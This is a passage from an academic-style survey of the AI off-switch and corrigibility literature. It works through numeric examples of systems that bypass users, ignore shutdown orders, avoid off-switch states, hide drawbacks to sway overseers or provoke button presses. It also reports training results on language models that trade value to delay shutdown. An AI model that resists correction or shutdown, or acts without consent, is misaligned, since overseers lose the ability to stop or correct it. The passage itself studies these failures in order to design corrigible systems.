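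A system may also lack the evidence to settle on precise probabilities. Suppose it works with a range of probabilities and judges each option by the lowest expected value in that range. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants a room. Booking is worth 12 if she does and −8 if she does not, so its expected value is +2. The system could ask her, but its question is badly worded, and it cannot tell whether "yes" would mean "yes, book" or "yes, cancel". It puts the chance of the first meaning anywhere from 10% to 90%. After either answer, the chance that she wants the room is also anywhere from 10% to 90%. The lowest expected value of booking is then −6, so the system would not book. Because it can foresee this, it prefers to book without asking.

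Finally, a system might doubt that it will process the answer correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is too hard to compute in general, and Neth adds that any physical system can malfunction, so a sophisticated one should allow for this. In the hotel case, a fault inside the system that turns a yes into a no has the same effect as a fault in the connection to the user. A system that puts the chance of such an internal fault above 1.2% will not ask.

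None of these problems arises if the human is always right, the system receives her answer correctly and her decision takes effect automatically. Waiting then results in the better of U and 0 whatever U is, so a system can defer without precise probabilities, updating or any particular attitude to risk. But if her answer might be wrong, a designer has to choose whether to make it binding. Doing so gives a confident system a reason to avoid asking, while leaving the system free to choose means that it may decline to receive her answer or may receive it and act against it.

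Small errors in updating may not matter much in practice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a system learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to act, defer or do nothing. Three ways of approximating the right beliefs led to similar decisions, but a system that kept only its best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. The simulated problems were small, but the results suggest that ignoring uncertainty threatens deference more than estimating it roughly does.

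Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer. Strong assumptions, such as expected-utility maximization, certain updating and perfect access to human preferences, make a proof possible, but it may not apply to real systems. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but guarantee very little. Assumptions that are "just right" may exist, but Neth thinks we know too little about future AI to be confident of finding them. Clark similarly expects uncertain systems to prefer deference only if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational.

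The dilemma is a good reason not to call deference guaranteed, but we can't infer from it how often deference will fail. Neth argues that misleading answers are common enough to make failures a real possibility, and that even one failure could be catastrophic if the system's action is irreversible. The hotel calculation suggests that the danger is greatest when a system is almost sure of what people want but is wrong.

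### A rational human who cannot see everything

A human who reasons perfectly can still give wrong answers if she lacks information. The original game assumes that she knows everything the system knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but keep the others that favor deference: the human is rational, the system shares her payoff, and asking her does not lower that payoff.

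In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for a user. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

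| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1. But she cannot see what kind of code it is, so when it is legacy code, she blocks it on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it would fail.

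The assistant does best to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code, for which her answers are always right. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4. The assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though they have the same objective and she reasons perfectly.

Garber and colleagues prove that the system can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can reduce deference. They show this with a variant in which the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always asking. When she can see the whole number, it does best by running one of two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the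 two divide the decisions more efficiently, and the better division happens to involve fewer questions.

The assistant could remedy this by telling the user which type of code it has. She would then get every decision right, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant would never need to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a system that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass the human. However, they also prove that a little more communication can reduce deference. For example, suppose the human sees one of four situations, the system sees one of three cases, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

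| Human sees | Case X | Case Y | Case Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −4 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −4 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 7 |
| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the system cannot send any messages, it does best by always waiting. The human then allows the action only in situation 4, for an expected payoff of 2.5. If the system can send either of two signals, it does best by using them to tell her whether the case is X or Y and acting on its own in case Z, which raises the payoff to 3.25. Always waiting would yield at most 3.08, because two signals cannot distinguish three cases. With a third signal, always waiting is best again, with a payoff of 3.92.

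Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The file-deletion example seems plausible, though, since a coding assistant often knows more about the code while its user knows more about where it will run. Designers could instead give the system a separate goal of deferring that outranks all its other goals, as Nayebi does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In the file-deletion example, always deferring would lower the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1 unless the system could also tell the user what it had found.

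### Whether a system that knows better should defer

If the system's beliefs are right and its payoff includes everything the human cares about, nothing has gone wrong in these examples. The system bypasses her only when doing so serves her better on average, and a user would presumably rather have 7/4 than 1. The same reasoning explains why the toddler should not be given an off switch.

Neth answers that we should approve of the system's choice only if its starting beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed that the system would defer even though designers cannot write down people's preferences correctly. But if the system defers only when it starts with suitable beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

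Suppose that 2% of the user's answers are wrong and the system believes the room is worth between −10 and 90, when the evidence supports −40 to 60. The system books without asking, which is worth 10, but asking would have been worth 17.5. If its belief had been right, being bound by the user's answer would have lost her only 0.3. She should therefore want it to be bound even if she sees only a 5% chance that it has made this mistake. The system decides whether to ask using its own beliefs, which she need not share. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff a system maximizes may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a system that avoids shutdown to get a higher payoff can still be a concern.

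The reply also conflates knowledge of facts with knowledge of values. In the file-deletion game, the assistant knows a fact that the user does not, but it has no special insight into whether she wants her files deleted. It can report the fact and let her decide, which preserves her veto and has a higher payoff than either asking without explanation or acting without asking her. This fails when there is no time to explain, or when the facts are too numerous or too technical for her to use.

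Deference is harder to justify when the system knows her values better than she does. A system might correctly predict from her past behavior that she will regret turning down a room. But her answers are also how she would show the system that it had misjudged her. In Neth's example with 2% errors, a system that was free to ignore her would override every refusal, and 84% of those refusals would be genuine. The calculation also counts only what the room is worth to her. If she minded the system booking without permission by more than 0.32 on the same scale, a system that took this into account would do better to ask and accept her answer. The system would then have to know that she valued having her decisions respected, and the designers might have left that out.

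Systems will probably have less incentive to defer as they improve. A system that learns more about a user becomes surer of what she wants, so it tolerates fewer errors in her answers. In the hotel examples, the highest tolerable error rate fell from 31% to 1.2% and then to 0.01%. People will probably also make more errors as the actions they have to judge become more complicated. The incentive to defer can therefore disappear even if the system remains just as devoted to the user's interests. Better explanations would help by making her answers more accurate.

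But a human who relies on the system's explanations may stop judging its proposals independently. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers when people should trust an AI system over human experts, and argues that they should weigh even a very reliable system's output alongside their own reasons rather than let it replace those reasons. An overseer who simply adopts the system's view of a proposal adds nothing to the system's judgment by approving the proposal.

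The system may also have a reason to control what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues) shows that this can happen even when the system is trying to help her, including when she is noisily rational. For example, if a minor drawback makes a good option look like a close call, the system could hide the drawback so that she is less likely to refuse by mistake. The off switch would still work, but the system would have influenced her decision about whether to use it.

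## Deference when the model of human values is wrong

Neth objected that designers who cannot write down people's values would instead have to get the system's starting beliefs about those values right. They could fail by leaving the human's real values out of the possibilities the system considers. No amount of evidence would then lead the system to those values, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the possibilities the system started with. The proofs in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assume that the human and the system both know the right prior. The paper concedes that this is unlikely in practice and leaves the effects of other priors to future work.

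### Why a system with a correct model sometimes disobeys

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that learns a human's values from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the system either takes it or chooses another. They share a reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, such as the price, noise and location of a hotel room. Only the human knows the weights. Milli and colleagues define the system's *obedience* as the probability that it follows her order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects from choosing for itself instead of always following her orders.

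They prove that the best possible system with a correct model never has a negative autonomy advantage. It can always follow the order, so it does something else only when the evidence favors another action. This system always obeys a human who always orders the best action, but it does better by sometimes disobeying if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses between an action worth 10 and one worth 0, and orders the better one 80% of the time. An obedient system earns 8 on average. A system that has learned her values earns 10, so its autonomy advantage is 2 and its obedience is 80%.

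A designer who forces a system always to obey gives up the advantage it could gain by learning what a person wants from her orders. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the system takes longer to reach it because her orders are noisier evidence. As the system learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the correct orders.

### Missing features and extra ones

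The result can reverse when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 possible actions at each step and a human who cared about 10 features and sometimes made mistakes. They gave the system a model with too few or too many features.

A system whose model was missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a system that always did as she said. A system whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the right model. Its advantage stayed positive and eventually reached the same maximum as with the right model.

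For example, suppose three suppliers sell a soda for $1.00, $1.20 and $1.40. The owner of a vending business tells the system to buy from the $1.20 supplier because it is the only one that has never lied to her. If the system's model of her values includes only price, it can represent only a preference for low prices or for high ones. Neither would make the $1.20 supplier her best choice, so the system treats the order as a mistake and never follows it. If the model also includes honesty, it can account for her choice.

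A system that acts on its own estimate of a person's values will follow her order only if some weighting of the features in its model would make the ordered action the best one. With 10 possible actions and one feature, at most two actions can be the best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. With 10 features, any of the 10 actions normally can be.

Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This advice is sensible, but it helps only with features somebody has thought of, and Premise 1 is that people will probably overlook something.

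They also propose a way for a system to detect that its model is missing something. It uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make the human's orders so far most probable. An estimate from a single order should nearly always lead the system to the action she ordered, provided that the model includes everything she cares about. So the system obeys her first ten orders and checks whether the estimate from each one alone would have led it to the same action. It starts to act on its own estimate if nearly all of them pass, and otherwise keeps obeying. The owner's order from the $1.20 supplier would fail the check. In the simulations, the check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

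The maximum likelihood estimate also protects against misjudging how error-prone the human is. A noisily rational person's choices depend only on the ratio of her weights to her error level β, so if the system assumes a β twice the true value, its estimated weights also double and its ranking of the actions stays the same. The estimate that would be best with a correct model lacks this protection because it combines her orders with a prior.

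Other errors about behavior can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in a system's model of people's behavior can lead to very large errors in the values it infers. Even with a perfect model of behavior, several sets of values usually fit the same choices, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This does no harm as long as the same action is best under all of them, but that may not be true in a new situation.

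Lazarski and Fernández Fisac discuss a similar worry about their own proposal, a robot that reads people's actions as deliberate signals: it might depend more on people meaning to signal. They answer that, even if its model of people is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do than one that assumes they act as if they were alone does.

### A sign error that no order can fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's reason to accept shutdown. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the paper's first game, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the system scores the risky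 action at 2 + 52θ. A system with this error does not detect it.

| | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Value to the faulty system | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty system is uncertain about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence, as it should under the theory. But it scores the risky action higher than the safe one for both values of θ, so her orders can't change its choice. If she orders the safe action, it concludes that she has made a mistake.

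The error occurs together with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever she does. The best she can achieve is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

An off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it. Suppose the risky action first takes the system to a state where the human can order it to shut down, and shutting down has a value of 0. The faulty system calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing, so it ignores the order.

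Carey then changes the game so that the programmers have hard-coded the shutdown, and the order takes effect whatever the system believes. The human can now order the safe action and, if the system takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This gain disappears if the system can reach the risky outcome without passing through the state with the switch. The system believes that people occasionally give orders at random, so going through that state involves a small risk of an accidental shutdown. The faulty system therefore avoids that state, and the expected value is negative again. The programmers could give the system a large reward for shutting down, but then a working system would also shut down and achieve nothing. Carey also considers a simple form of utility indifference, which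 compensates a system for what it loses by shutting down, and finds it too brittle.

The size of the effect depends on numbers that Carey chose. If the chance of the sign error is *f*, the human's best expected payoff without a hard-coded switch is 1.5 − 25.5*f*, which is positive when *f* is below about 6%. With a possible loss of 1,000 instead of 50, *f* would have to be below about 0.3%. So a principal could reasonably rely on a well-tested system's own willingness to defer when little is at stake, but would need far more confidence in its programming when the possible loss is large.

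Carey also makes a more general point that does not depend on the numbers. The theorems of Milli and colleagues and of the off-switch game assume that the system's beliefs about the human's values are sound, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where something in the system is faulty.

The check for missing features has a similar weakness. Carey imagines a system that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and performs the bad one whenever it selects either. It observes the human repeatedly taking the good action, predicts her perfectly and passes the check. From then on it takes the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the system will never shut down.

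Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. As the detour shows, the system must also have no incentive to avoid or remove the module.

### Learning from people and then acting alone

A system that is uncertain about human values can also stop deferring to people even when its software works exactly as its designers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The entry on this problem in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a system that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. The system starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and infers that the right one must be the second or the third.

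Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, makes the three possibilities blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. Suppose that the best result the system could achieve is worth 100 if it makes the right thing and 0 if it makes the wrong one. People know what they want but are less capable, so they would achieve 60 on their own. Once the system has ruled out blue paperclips, it has these options:

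| Option | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make yellow staples | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept shutdown and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which it is, then act | 100 | 100 | 100, less the cost of resisting and learning |

Without the last option, the system would accept shutdown, and would do so even more readily if it were less certain. With a hundred equally likely goals instead of two, people would have to achieve only a little more than 1 for shutdown to be the best choice. But greater uncertainty does not make the last option worse unless it makes learning harder. In this example, the system avoids shutdown as long as resisting and learning together reduce the value achieved by less than 40.

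Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a system with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky adds that the system can foresee that it will learn more, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now even if it is still very uncertain.

If the system's set of possible values includes the right one, and it learns correctly, it will end up doing what people want. Otherwise, all the evidence it can collect may lead it to the wrong values. Arbital compares such a system to one that had those values as a fixed objective from the start. The learning system has the same reason to resist shutdown, and it also has a reason to resist any change to its prior that would lead it to different values.

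Designers can't solve this by making people's values impossible to learn. The system defers only because it believes that what people do after a shutdown will reflect the right values, and a system that believes this can learn those values by watching people. If it can't resolve some uncertainty, it will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as it would act on any fixed objective.

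Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with a system that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and uncertain only about the color. People trying to switch it off point out that it does not know their favorite color, which they would probably use a lot if left to themselves. The system asks what the color is, and when they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

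### Where Russell and Yudkowsky disagree

Stuart Russell replied to this argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published with the post. In his view, the paperclip system shows only that a system with a known, fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Its false certainty could arise only if its designers gave every goal except paperclips a probability of zero. A system with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning.

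He also applies the off-switch game to the last option in the table. Avoiding shutdown to keep observing is itself an action, and people might object to it, perhaps because the system is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the system is certain the action is harmless, it should let them decide.

Russell argues that specifying a method for learning values can be easier than specifying the values, so learning values does not merely move the specification problem up a level. Similarly, a person cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in her head, but she can write down a method for finding it and prove that the method is correct. Russell also argues that a small error might not matter. If a system's final objective still gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than they could be unaided.

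Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he points out that a system stops deferring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He also argues that a perfect rule would produce what he calls a *sovereign*, a system that people could not stop but that is so good nobody would need to. If the programmers got one line of the rule wrong, the system would not let them correct it. He believes that any rule anyone can state today would lead a system to values very far from human ones.

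According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's arguments work unless a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that people are unable to correct, in which case Yudkowsky's do. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* did not find fully updated deference "very compelling" as an objection, but rejected utility uncertainty as a solution for superintelligent systems on other grounds. The commenter accepted that such uncertainty matters only while there is still something to learn about the utility function.

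This last point seems hard to avoid, since deference that comes from uncertainty fades as a system learns. Permanent deference has to come from another source. Russell can accept this fading because he expects the system to have learned the right values by then.

However, his 99.9% figure assumes what is in dispute. It describes how well people do after the system has maximized its objective, and a model that looks 99.9% accurate beforehand does not guarantee that result. The railway objective that Cross and colleagues describe was right about three of the four switch settings, and the system still chose the crash. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that the most dangerous error is to leave something out, which is also the error that made Milli and colleagues' system disobey when it should not have. Yudkowsky does not prove that every rule people can state will go wrong this badly,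 but the case for oversight requires much less than that. It requires only a substantial chance of a harmful error that the system would not let people correct.

Considering a much richer set of values can make such an error less likely. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built describes its guesses about a user's intent in ordinary language, so they can include anything a language model can generate. It can also add new guesses as the conversation goes on, whereas a value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero forever. But it considers only a few guesses at a time, and a possibility that the language model never generates has no influence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that designers may lack trustworthy priors or robust estimates of how people with different intents would behave.

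### If there is no true utility to learn

Russell and Yudkowsky both write as if people had a true utility function, although Yudkowsky calls this a simplification. *The Specification Trap* argues that no such function exists and objects that assistance games assume one. It relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values like liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks any two outcomes or counts them as equal. If Berlin is right, some pairs of outcomes cannot be compared this way, so no utility function can represent everything people value.

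Suppose a system moderates online posts and has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. On this view, there are no correct weights for these values, so the system could not learn them from people's behavior, however much data it had.

*The Specification Trap* adds two difficulties. People's choices do not settle what they ought to want, since the same choice can express a deep commitment, a whim, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system. A system can also change what people's values mean in practice. For example, designers might teach an assistant to get a user's consent before it takes any important step. If the user comes to trust it as she would a friend, she may approve things she would once have refused. Her approval still meets the definition of consent that the assistant learned, though it may not be the kind of consent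 that mattered.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) offers defenders of assistance games a formal reply. It first shows how a system can mistake incommensurable values for irrationality. Suppose the vending business owner cares about both profit and fairness. A certain kind of refund is worth −4 to her in profit and +6 in fairness, and she has no settled way to compare the two. If she must choose, she weighs them as best she can on the day. Her weight on profit averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest goes to fairness. She grants the refund when her weight on profit is below 0.6, which happens about 84% of the time.

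A system that assumes she has one utility function, and gives profit and fairness equal weight, values the refund at

0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1.

The system takes the other 16% of her decisions to be mistakes. If it is certain of its estimate, it expects 0.84 from asking her and 1 from paying the refund at once, so it bypasses her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for training language models this way, making people pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them.

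As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the system keep a separate score for each value. One option then beats another only under a rule such as Pareto dominance, which requires it to be at least as good on every score and better on at least one. They prove that if the human is rational in this wider sense, deferring to her is never worse than acting or doing nothing, whether or not the system is uncertain. They also expect such a system to defer more often, because several scores are harder to estimate than one.

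However, "never worse" is a weak guarantee. Paying the refund at once also counts as no worse than asking, because it does better on fairness and worse on profit. The system therefore has no reason to prefer consulting the owner over bypassing her, or the reverse. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a system in this position takes no action. Somebody would have to build that rule in, since it doesn't follow from the system's goal of helping her.

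*The Specification Trap* objects that keeping several scores only postpones the problem. When the system has to act, it must use some implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. The paper rejects asking a person because people cannot decide every case. That is a serious drawback for a system that moderates millions of posts, but much less so for one that asks its owner about an unusual refund. Asking a person in the second case is what the case for oversight supports.

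Defenders could also propose that the system learn how people want it to resolve conflicts between their values. *The Specification Trap* replies that these preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way. This seems right for a society, whose members disagree about how to settle their disagreements. But the sole owner of a business may not need a neutral way to rank profit and fairness, because she has the authority to decide what the business does. The system can follow her decision without treating it as evidence of a hidden ranking.

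Incommensurable values are also less of a problem when the possible harm is severe. A blackout is bad for safety, fairness and profit alike, so a principal can want the power to prevent one without knowing how to trade these off. *The Specification Trap* accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, and that Russell's approach improves on a fixed target. It is mainly about highly autonomous systems that change the world faster than anyone can update their values. For those systems, a learned model of what people want is a weak basis for deference, because the system may have changed what people want by the time it relies on the model.

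## Designing systems to accept correction whatever their objective

Uncertainty about human values gives a system a reason to accept correction only if its model of those values is roughly right. In Carey's games, a single sign error removed that reason. The alternative is to make accepting correction a separate property of the system, one that holds even when the objective is wrong and the system is certain that it is right.

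Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what this would involve. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves their power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues consider a system with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

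1. The system has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

The fifth requirement makes the problem hard, because a machine that does nothing meets the other four. Thornley also includes it in a shorter definition of the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

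Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no reason to resist correction than simply add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. A system with such penalties would still gain by changing its programmers' minds, so it would look for ways to do this that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

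### Compensating a system for shutdown

Rewarding the system for shutting down can remove its reason to resist. In the finish-or-resist example, finishing the task was worth 10 to the system, there was a 20% chance that someone would stop it, and resisting subtracted 1 from its payoff. Suppose the system also receives *c* if it shuts down on command. Leaving the button alone is then worth 8 + 0.2*c* and resisting is worth 9, so the system resists if *c* is below 5. If it can also guarantee that someone presses the button, and doing so subtracts 1 from its payoff, this option is worth *c* − 1, and the system will choose it if *c* is above 11.25.

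Any reward between 5 and 11.25 therefore works, but the range depends on how hard it is to manipulate people. If resisting and provoking each subtract only 0.1 from the system's utility, the range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.125. The right reward also changes with the system's prospects. If it learns that its task is worth 30, a reward of 10 is far too low.

*Utility indifference* adjusts the reward automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduces the idea with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A very capable system would take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, U_N is the system's normal objective, U_S is an objective that favors safe shutdown, and *a* is the system's action before anyone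 decides whether to press the button. The combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if someone does,

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first part of f gives the system what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second part cancels what it expects from the shutdown objective. In the example, a system that leaves the button alone expects 10 whether or not someone presses it, and a system that resists expects 9 either way, so it doesn't resist. Once someone presses the button, f is a constant that the system can no longer affect, so it does whatever is best by U_S and shuts down.

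Soares and colleagues prove that such a system won't give up any value under its normal objective to change the chance that someone presses the button. But they also prove that, until someone presses it, the system behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. This has two bad consequences.

The first is neglect. Suppose the system writes control software for construction machines. If nobody presses the button, software that ignores it is worth 10. Software that halts the machines safely when the button is pressed takes slightly longer to write, so it is worth 9.99. If someone does press the button, machines that keep running score −1,000 by the shutdown objective and machines that halt score 0. The compensation for the dangerous software is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which brings its total after a press back up to 10. The system therefore writes the dangerous software because its total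 is higher by 0.01.

The second is that the system may have a reason to cause a press after all. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the system builds the arm. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing result so that people will press the button for it.

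Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later variant called *causal indifference*, in which the system considers what would happen if somebody outside it set the button to pressed or unpressed. Setting the button from outside gives the system no information about the coin, so it gains nothing by building the arm. A causally indifferent system also has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that ignore it. However, it has no reason to make sure the human knows enough to give the right instruction.

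### No preference about when to stop

Indifference is fragile because it depends on two numbers being exactly equal. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why no single score can produce the behavior people want. Suppose a vending system could end the year with a profit of 10 or 12, or be shut down in June. Its owner wants it to work for 12 rather than 10, but not to spend anything on causing or preventing the shutdown. If it scored the shutdown as equal to both profits, it would have to score 10 and 12 as equal, and would have no reason to work for the larger profit.

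The system's preferences therefore have to be *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. A small improvement to one option in such a pair need not make the system prefer it, whereas any small improvement would if the two were equally good.

Thornley proposes building systems whose preferences are incomplete in this way. A *trajectory* is everything a system does from start to shutdown. The system may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Preference here is defined by behavior, so a system prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

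In practice, a system seldom knows when someone will shut it down, and resisting only changes the odds of early or late shutdown. Thornley then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Someone who is happy to pick her ice cream flavor by spinning a wheel won't bribe the seller to bias it. So a system with no preference between early and late shutdown won't give anything up to make either more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.

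In a test prompt from the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a speech for a mayor and will be shut down after either 60,000 or 110,000 steps. The model can spend time changing the odds of each shutdown time, but the speech will then be worse.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
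| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A system that maximizes its expected score changes the odds, but a neutral system leaves them alone. It compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and leaving the odds alone scores higher both times, with 4 against 3 and 9 against 8. Thornley shows that, under some further assumptions, a neutral system maximizes expected utility as if it could not affect when it will shut down. It can still plan ahead. For example, if it gives equal weight to early and late shutdown, it will give up a gain of 1 now for a gain of 3 later.

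The argument holds only if resisting shutdown would make the system worse off for at least one possible shutdown time and better off for none. This is usually true, since resistance takes time and computing power that the system could use for its task. But a system might build a factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site, making the switch useless without aiming to prevent shutdown. Several switches in different places would make such an accident less likely.

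### Training a system to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues train systems this way by having them repeat the same task many times and reducing the reward for choosing the same trajectory length too often. The reward in round *i* is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number below 1, *a* is how often the system has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is what it achieved, and *m* is the most it could have achieved in a trajectory of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, a system that chose the longer one in the first two rounds gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again, but 1.11 times for switching. The system cannot remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then perform as well as possible for that length.

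*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tested this reward on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues trained more capable agents on 976 small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. Agents with the ordinary reward always chose the same run length on a given test grid. Agents with the new reward scored about 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of randomness. They also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents with the new reward from relying too heavily on the training grids.

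The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen chose the longer trajectory 99.5% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, while still picking the better option for each length. The more important test used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, where, unlike in the training prompts, the models could only change the odds. After training, the average probability of giving something up to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which this was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

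This is encouraging, since the models had never seen such prompts in training. But in the theory, a neutral system never gives anything up to delay shutdown. If a model chose according to its probabilities and had a 30% chance of doing so each time, the chance that it would decline ten independent opportunities in a row would be only about 3%. The prompts also stated the odds and scores and listed the options, whereas a system that manages a business has to work out which of its actions affect its chance of shutdown.

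*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a theoretical objection called *trammelling*. Suppose the vending system causes a shutdown in some years that would have ended with a profit of 10, and prevents one in an equal number of other years, which can then end with a profit of 12. The overall chance of shutdown stays the same and the average profit in the remaining years rises, so the result is better by the system's own preferences. But its owner no longer controls which years she stops it in.

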